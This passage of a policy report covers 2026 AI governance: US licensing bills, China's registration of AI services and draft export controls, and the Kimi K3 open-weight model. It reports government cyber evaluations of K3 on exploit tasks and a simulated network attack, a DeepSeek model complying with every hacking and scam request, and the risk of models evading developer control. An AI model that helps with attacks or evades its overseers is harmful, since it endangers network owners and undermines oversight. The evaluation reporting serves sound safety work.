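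### Protection for incumbents

Licensing can protect established companies from competition. Applying for a licence takes lawyers, tests and time, which cost a start-up a much larger share of its money than OpenAI. Companies that help to write the rules can also favour methods they already use. Critics made this point about Altman's proposal in 2023, and it also applies to Anthropic's draft, because Anthropic is itself a regulated company.

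This objection applies most strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill would not automatically remove existing chatbots, so today's leading companies could keep selling them while a newcomer waited for permission to build its first large model. But the pause would also stop the leaders' next models, and a rival below the threshold could use the time to catch up.

Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act answer that its heaviest duties depend on a company's spending. In a press release, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argued that this lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. The answer is fairly convincing for the bill as introduced, since a company that has spent less than $10 billion on AI in three years would not need a verification organisation. Such exemptions are a weakness if a small company builds a dangerous model cheaply, for example by training it on a larger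 model's answers.

### Expertise and state capacity

A licensing authority has to judge models that its own staff may not understand, and leading laboratories pay very high salaries to people who do. A wrong approval could be worse than no approval if customers took it as proof of safety.

The FRONTIER Act would move much of the work to private verification organisations. Commerce would still have to decide which of them were competent, and it would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules. Few organisations may qualify at first, since they must be independent of the AI industry, where most of the experts work. The bill would make them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity might persuade more of them to enter the market, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. Their main remaining reason would be the threat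 of losing their licence if a model they verified proves inadequately protected.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that before committing itself to detailed rules, the government needs technical staff, reliable information about what developers are doing and the ability to act quickly. The June order gives their argument some support, because officials had a legal power of sorts but did not describe the danger or fit the restriction to it.

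However, it is hard to build capacity and legal authority one after the other. CAISI can test GPT-5.6 because OpenAI cooperates, and better staff would not help it test models from a company that refused. A first statute could require access, reports and notice of incidents, and Congress could add prior approval later if testing showed a need. The reporting sections of the FRONTIER Act come close to this, and Congress could pass them before the dispute over emergency orders is settled.

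### Thresholds that age

Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it in advance, but it is a poor measure of danger and gets worse over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third, a developer could match an older 10^26 model with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the new model, even though it would be as dangerous as the old one.

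The Act tells officials to take such advances into account when they review the threshold every two years, but they may only raise it. Raising it makes sense when models above the threshold have become common and harmless, but if smaller models become dangerous, officials would need to lower it, and only Congress could do that. The authority should be able to move the threshold in both directions.

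*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulators should cover companies, for example those that spend very large sums on AI research, rather than individual models above a computing threshold. Training computation is a weaker guide to a model's abilities now that developers also improve models after the main training run and let them use more computing while they answer. Many risks also belong to the company as a whole, such as weak protection against theft or careless use of an unreleased model. A company-based rule could apply to all of these, whatever the size of each model.

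The FRONTIER Act already takes part of this approach. Large developers would have to report on the risks of internal use about every three months, and their duties would grow with revenue and spending. But the Act applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, so one that spent $20 billion on AI and kept every model slightly below that figure would be exempt. A purely company-based trigger, however, would cover Kestrel only if a rich laboratory built it. A sensible compromise is to regulate the largest spenders as companies and add a capability test for dangerous models from anyone else.

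### Rivals abroad

Foreign developers can improve their models without waiting for an American licence. If approval took six months, customers might switch to foreign products, and the United States would lose influence over how people use AI. Trump has made American competitiveness central to his policy, and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

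This objection counts most against a long pause or a slow licence. A power to stop developers has little effect on the AI race until the government uses it. Thune told reporters that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the race. The Sanders–Casar bill can meet the objection only through an international agreement, which it calls for. Without one, a permanent ban would keep American companies from building superintelligence while leaving foreign developers free to try.

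Congress can also apply the same rule to foreign companies that sell in the United States. The FRONTIER Act appears to reach them, because its definition of a developer covers any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce. Enforcing an order abroad would be harder.

### After the November elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. By early December, none of the four designs had become law. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

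Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Politico reported that Trahan is now rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for systems that help to build their successors.

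The most contested change concerns state laws. In a summary of 19 November, Trahan proposed that the federal rules override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to lead their caucus, also rejects federal rules that would stop states from going further. Technology companies want a single set of national rules. Their trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Letting states keep stricter laws would make the bill more attractive to Democrats but remove the companies' main reason to support it.

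According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the election. The Sanders–Casar bill remained in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before the session ended.

Trump could also veto any bill. He said in September that existing laws were adequate, which Reuters took to suggest that he would not sign new ones. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the new Democratic majority will need four Republican votes to send him a bill. If he vetoes it and every member votes, an override will take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which is 11 more than the Democrats have in the Senate and up to 31 more than they have in the House.

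## A licensing system in operation: China's registration of AI services

Since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect, China has required something close to permission before a company offers an AI service to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other government bodies. By 31 October 2026, the CAC had cleared 1,245 services. Members of the US Congress are still debating whether a company should need permission before it releases an AI model.

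### Who has to apply

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). If the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The phrase comes from older internet rules, and a law-firm guide by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, lists the same test in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and short-video apps. The test is broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot, since users can ask chatbots about politics.

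The Measures exclude companies that use a model only internally and universities that only study one. Foreign services that reach the Chinese public must comply, and the CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures against any that break the rules.

A provider with its own model applies for a national filing through its local cyberspace office. An app that merely calls a filed model through an API needs only a local registration, so a travel company could build a booking assistant on Alibaba's Qwen without repeating the national procedure. Either way, the app must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

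A filing is legally less than an administrative permit, which the Measures mention separately. Providers still wait for their filing number before they launch, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the result as a licensing regime.

### The test and the wait

An applicant tests its own service, or pays another firm to do it. It submits the results with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The pass marks come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It later became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. TC260-003 sets these minimum requirements:

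| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| General question bank | 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks; at least 90% acceptable answers in a random sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions; it must refuse at least 95% of a random 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions; it may refuse at most 5% of a random 300 |
| Training data | At least 98% acceptable items in a sample of 4,000 that people check by hand |

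Some of the questions that a model should answer are about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about China.

The Measures set no deadline for a decision. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials also put their own questions to the models, many on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies for advice and passed on the second attempt, and that the process took months.

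Apple may have waited much longer. It launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 but completed its Chinese filing for iPhones only on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). The filing number contains the digits 20250616, which may be the application date. If so, the review took almost thirteen months. Apple also planned to build Alibaba's Qwen into the Chinese version, so some of the delay since 2024 may have had commercial or technical causes.

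The regulator is clearing more services than before. The latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 national filings and 955 local registrations. At the end of 2025 there were 748 national filings and 435 local registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC accepted 497 national filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these totals do not equal the number of models or companies. Alibaba, for example, has separate filings for its text and image models. The totals also exclude applicants who failed or gave up.

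### Political content, data and what the test omits

Of the 31 risks in TC260-003, eight concern violations of "core socialist values" and nine discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice. The Measures forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorist or obscene content and false information. They also require providers to use lawful sources for training data, get consent to use personal data, and protect what users type.

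Some of this resembles European data-protection rules, but much of it is political censorship. Zou and Zhang's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* describes the Measures as aimed at the risks of public-facing services. None of the pass marks shows whether a model could evade its developer's control, break into a well-defended network without human help, or help someone make a pathogen.

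The pass marks would be far too low for such dangers anyway. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 general questions and still pass. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude jokes or wrong dates, but one useful answer about making a pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The system also applies only once a service is offered to the public, so it would not cover an accident during testing like the Hugging Face break-in.

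After a service launches, its provider must stop any illegal output, retrain the model to correct it and report the case to the authorities. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. In 2026 the CAC also ran a campaign against abuses of AI. Its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The number of products is over eleven times the number of services with a national filing, though the products may have broken many different rules.

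### Published weights

The Measures regulate services and do not mention open-weight models. On the most natural reading, a developer that only publishes a model's weights is not providing a service. Anyone in China who runs a public chatbot with those weights becomes a provider and has to apply. A company in Kenya that does the same has no obligations to the CAC unless it serves the Chinese public. This reading is uncertain because the Measures' definition of providers includes those who offer services through APIs "and other means".

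This puts the closest scrutiny on hosted chatbots, the easiest form of release to reverse, and leaves out published weights, whose users can remove the refusals that the model would need to pass the test. The arrangement makes sense for a regulator concerned mainly with what people in China read, but it would be a badly incomplete defence against catastrophic misuse of AI.

### What the system costs developers

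Chinese developers came close to the American frontier while this system was running. The Straits Times reported that in the summer of 2026 they narrowed the gap with models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and often charged less. This is good evidence that a country can review public chatbots before launch and still have strong AI companies. It is much weaker evidence about other proposed licensing systems.

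The Chinese review does not stop a laboratory from training a model, using it internally or, apparently, publishing its weights. A rule like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would require permission for development itself, would delay work that the Chinese review does not restrict. Chinese developers also compete at home mainly with companies that face the same review, in a market of more than 700 million users of generative AI. American developers waiting for a licence would compete abroad with companies that are not subject to the same requirement.

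The effect of registration is hard to isolate, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the review, and limited access to advanced chips has probably held developers back far more. The successful laboratories are also the ones best able to pay for lawyers, data checkers and a second attempt at the test. A start-up that ran out of money while waiting would not appear in the official totals.

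The number of new companies gives no sign that registration deters founders. China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than in the same period of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026). But China had cleared or registered only 2,200 services and apps by the end of October, so most of these companies cannot have taken a product of their own through either procedure. Many may sell only to other businesses. The light procedure for apps built on a filed model probably helps small firms a good deal, but it makes them depend on the large developers whose models have already passed.

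### Limits on exporting China's best models

Registration governs what people in China can use. A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The government added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets to an American company, according to The Straits Times. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November. On 20 November the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still treated the revision as a proposal.

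One part took effect at once, and since 16 October a company has had to register with the commerce ministry before it transfers or licenses any of the listed technologies abroad, or lets a foreign owner take control of them. This registration is separate from the CAC's registration of services and is not an export licence.

The draft would require a licence to export a large model's weights, source code and other core technology if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model appeared to reach the computing threshold, and that the largest training runs were at about a fifth of it. Four recent models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The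 top-ten condition is much less predictable, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

The rules for a covered model would also depend on how a company offers it abroad, according to commerce ministry answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The draft would treat a model that needs a licence as follows.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
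| Foreigners use the model through an API, app or website | No export licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Someone abroad uses weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Beijing's draft therefore treats hosted access in the opposite way from the US Commerce Department's June order, which treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export. The draft mainly protects the technology and leaves foreigners free to buy its output. It would be hardest on foreign banks or ministries that want a Chinese developer to install an unpublished model on their own machines so that their data stays there.

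The draft also covers some of the dangers that the CAC's test omits. It would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and require a licence to export advanced tools that find software flaws. These rules would apply only to exports, so they would not require a developer to test its model for such abilities before offering it to the public in China.

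Developers can still publish weights, but the government would have a point at which to intervene. Officials promise that automatic licences will be nearly immediate. On 22 October, a social media account of the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. That is encouraging for open-weight developers, though it comes from a government outlet defending a new policy. JT&N warns companies not to rely on the automatic licences until the final rules appear.

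Some developers became more cautious after the draft. In November, The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* reported that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. The timing suggests a link to the draft, but Alibaba could also have withheld the weights to earn more from hosted access.

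### Foreign money in Chinese AI companies

The government has also acted against foreign ownership. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. A Chinese security review later led to the deal being reversed. The new registration rule covers changes of ownership like this one. ChinaTalk concludes that a similar sale would need an export licence under the final catalogue, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

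The evidence for other measures comes from press reports. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* cites a Reuters report from the summer of 2026 that the commerce ministry had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks also covered tighter limits on who may invest in AI start-ups, and one source said officials had suggested punishing leaks of AI technology under national security law. Announcement 48 includes a milder version of the export limits, with easy terms for open-weight models, but no general limit on investors and no new offence. A Business Standard column says officials ordered Moonshot to get government approval before accepting foreign venture capital, but it cites no document for the order.

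## Kimi K3 and the proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. Because the weights are public, no government order can take K3 offline the way the June order took Fable 5 offline. Lawfare reported that independent measures placed K3 within one generation of the American frontier. Officials in Washington soon threatened sanctions and discussed making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. By early December, the main federal restrictions on Chinese models still covered only one developer, DeepSeek, and applied only to government systems and contractors.

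### Price and performance

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. Moonshot published it under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At its release, K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge. It scored behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared K3's price and speed with those of other leading models.

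| Model | Developer's country | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of running the whole index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
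| GLM-5.2 | China | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3's price per token makes it look cheaper than it is, because it produced about 130 million tokens on the index's tests, roughly twice the median for other models. Its tokens cost about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the whole set of tests cost only 29% less. K3 was also the slowest of the six. Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand.

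### The joint British and American tests

On 23 July, four days before K3's weights came out, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in exploiting a software flaw, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks the month before. But K3 never reached the final stage, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

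The evaluators also gave K3 ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, at "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI had used to test Mythos Preview. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that K3 can finish such an attack but gives little indication of how often.

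UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberate route to the target. K3 also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

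The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Most would-be attackers cannot get the American models without safeguards, so K3 could be more useful to them despite its lower scores, because the guarded models often refuse and K3 does not. Marginal risk is better measured by comparing K3 with GLM-5.2, which people could already download. K3 was a clear but moderate improvement over that model.

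### How far open-weight models trail

Before K3, GLM-5.2 was about five points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index. In July, UK AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models lag closed ones in cybersecurity. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks. Clark (2026), summarising the results in *Import AI 465*, reported that the gap had shrunk during 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

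Since early 2025, CAISI has also tracked how the best American and Chinese models perform on cyber tasks. A 400-point lead on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model 400 points above one that solves half the tasks would solve about 91%. Both countries' models have improved, but the Chinese ones still trailed in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

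In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued in November that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to trail by six months in cybersecurity. Its main evidence is an American developer's report in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, could build complete exploits about as well as the five-month-old Mythos Preview. The committee did not name the developer in its foreword, and an American laboratory has a commercial interest in such a finding. But if the finding is right, the defender-first window for Mythos-level abilities was already closing in September, well before Anthropic had expected.

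### The arguments for restriction

**Security and censorship.** CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, the reports found that the models had serious vulnerabilities and closely agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model in intrusions into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October.

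The committee compares dependence on Chinese models with dependence on equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Chinese models may be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, based its own model on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

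The Huawei comparison is weaker in one respect, because a supplier can stop sending spare parts and updates for a phone network, but Moonshot cannot take back a model that Airbnb or Anysphere already has on its servers. American companies risk losing the next version or having to pay more for it. The committee notes that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing's draft export rules could make future releases less certain.

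**Unfair competition.** The committee says that Chinese developers sell at a loss with help from state funds and subsidised computing, and that they copied American models by distillation. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5.

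Moonshot denied this, and the dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed much. Fable 5 was publicly available for three days in June and again from 1 July, about eighteen days in total before Moonshot announced K3. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who also thought that Fable 5 "likely had no impact".

The evidence about older Claude models is more specific. In February Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which it attributed about 3.4 million to Moonshot. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, named Moonshot among six Chinese companies linked to large distillation campaigns, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). No court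 has ruled on the claims.

Even if Moonshot did copy Claude's answers, this may not explain most of K3's ability. Taboga points out that a model trained only to imitate another does not learn to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose that it has a chance ε of leaving the original's path at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it leaves the path at least once in T steps is

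1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If the chance of an error at each step is 1%, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. K3 came second to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects, where such errors should accumulate. This suggests that Moonshot did substantial training of its own, although copied answers could still have saved it time and money.

### The arguments against a ban

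Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the administration, saying they depend on Chinese open-weight models because they cannot afford the leading closed ones. Suhail Doshi, of the start-up Particle, predicted that a ban would kill "hundreds of companies", according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that restrictions would entrench the largest laboratories.

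American developers use these models a great deal. In August, 60% of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, takes this figure from the House report, which also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's records are a poor guide to the whole market because they exclude companies that run models on their own machines and overrepresent customers who shop around.

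How much a start-up saves by using a Chinese open-weight model depends on which model it would otherwise choose. The Artificial Analysis tests cost almost five times as much to run with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GLM-5.2, but Grok 4.5, a hosted American model of similar ability to GLM-5.2, cost slightly less than GLM-5.2. A start-up that only needs cheap answers would therefore probably survive a ban, but one that has to alter the model or keep its data on its own servers would lose more. Airbnb told the committee that closed models gave it "limited flexibility".

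Uren also finds the committee's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". The committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models, but this is true of any AI system. He notes that DoorDash treats all model output as untrusted, checks that files have not been altered and uses several overlapping safeguards. Such precautions reduce the risk of hidden faults in a company's own systems. Neither they nor a ban on American companies using Chinese models would stop a criminal from using the same model to attack somebody else.

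### What the companies said and stood to gain

More than forty companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, AMD and Hugging Face, defended open models in a public letter that summer. They argued that closed models are not inherently safer, because intruders can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. Relying on a few closed systems also creates single points of failure.

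CEPA does not name Anthropic among the signatories. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that developers lose control of open-weight models once they release them. The warning is correct, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because the company sells only hosted access and would gain customers if Chinese models disappeared.

The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to people who run their own models, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and Hugging Face distributes the model files. OpenAI mainly sells closed models but has also published open-weight ones. A company can support open weights in general and still want fewer foreign rivals, so OpenAI's signature does not commit it to defending Chinese models. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, has called for official guidance that would make Chinese open-weight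 models legally riskier for American businesses to use.

### Do cheap open models undercut American developers?

Taboga, of the Bank of Italy, compared how share prices moved after the releases of K3 and DeepSeek R1. R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, cost less than a twentieth as much per token as OpenAI's o1-preview. The figures below are simple price changes from the first day's close to the last. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares, come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges.

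| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | n/a | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | n/a | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | n/a | −35.1% |

In Taboga's interpretation, R1 made investors doubt that AI would need so many chips, whereas K3 showed them that another company could supply a near-frontier model at the usual price. The heaviest losses after K3 fell on other Chinese laboratories that sell similar models and little else. Large American companies also have established customers, business software, data centres and contracts that assign responsibility when something goes wrong, and published model weights don't replace these.

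The share prices are weak evidence by themselves. Both periods were during an earnings season, and the July one also coincided with a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not try to separate these effects from K3's. The July period ended ten days before Moonshot published the weights, so investors were reacting to an announcement.

Usage data are more relevant to the claim. Between January 2025 and July 2026, weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter rose almost fortyfold, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens, but their share of all tokens on the platform fell from 64% to 23%. The share was still 62% in January 2026, so the first year after R1 is a poor guide to what followed.

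American developers have lost a large part of this price-sensitive market while selling far more than before. Some customers left completely, such as the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Nobody can tell from these figures how much more the American companies would have sold without Chinese competition, or whether they had to cut prices. The figures do not support the stronger claim that cheap open models were driving American developers out of business.

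### What each restriction could enforce

| Instrument | What the US government could enforce | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use | Removal from agencies' systems and contractors' work | Private use; adapted models whose origin nobody discloses |
| Rules for cloud hosts | Withdrawal of the model from American cloud services | Copies on private machines; hosts abroad |
| Entity List or sanctions | Limits on the developer's purchases and business with Americans | Use of weights that are already public |
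| General ban | Compliance by established American companies | Criminals, private copies, users abroad |

A ban on government use is the easiest to enforce because the government controls its own computers and can write conditions into contracts. A contractor that finds DeepSeek technology in its work for a civilian agency, including anything a subcontractor supplied, must report it within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Such reporting works only if suppliers know which model their product is built on.

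Governments could also control access to Chinese models through cloud companies. Making these companies liable for hosting the models would come close to a general ban for the many start-ups that rent their computing. But a customer can rent an empty server and load the weights itself, and cloud companies would have to inspect their customers' files to prevent that.

The Commerce Department's Entity List limits what Americans may export to a named company. Zhipu was already on the list when it released the model that alarmed the House committee, so a listing does not stop a developer from publishing weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most obvious chokepoint because a laboratory needs chips to train its next model, but limits on chips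 cannot affect K3 itself.

Under a general ban, officials would also have to decide how much of a derived model is still Chinese, for example if Anysphere adapts a Kimi model with its own data. Large companies would probably obey the ban because they have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. People who want the model for crime would be the most likely to ignore it, and start-ups would bear most of the burden.

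### Decisions by December 2026

Several federal bodies and states blocked DeepSeek on government devices in early 2025. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them, but it made the order public only on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued similar orders without giving reasons. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

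Homeland Security's main reasons were that DeepSeek stores users' data in China and that its iPhone app has serious vulnerabilities. These are good reasons to ban the app and the hosted service. They apply much less to weights that an agency runs on its own isolated servers, though the department also warned that the models could produce biased or harmful content.

In late July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Entity List designations for Chinese companies seemed certain. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had listed none of the open-weight developers over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile strengthened its defences, reporting that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. Sacks suggested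 that such measures made government action less urgent.

Two proposals in Congress would extend the government bans to more Chinese developers. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. It was still in committee in mid-November. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would make the Pentagon exclude models from ten named companies, including Moonshot, and any model "substantially derived" from theirs. Congress had not released the final defence bill by 4 December, though its leaders had agreed to add tougher limits on chip sales to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

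The House committee's November report proposed removing Chinese models from government systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. It did not recommend a general ban either. Its first group of recommendations was to build an American alternative.

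## Supporting American open-weight models instead

If American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, the government can support American models that they can download and adapt in the same way. Start-ups could keep using their current tools, and officials would not have to search anyone's servers for banned files. Promotion would reduce dependence on Chinese developers but, like a ban, would not stop criminals from using models that are already public.

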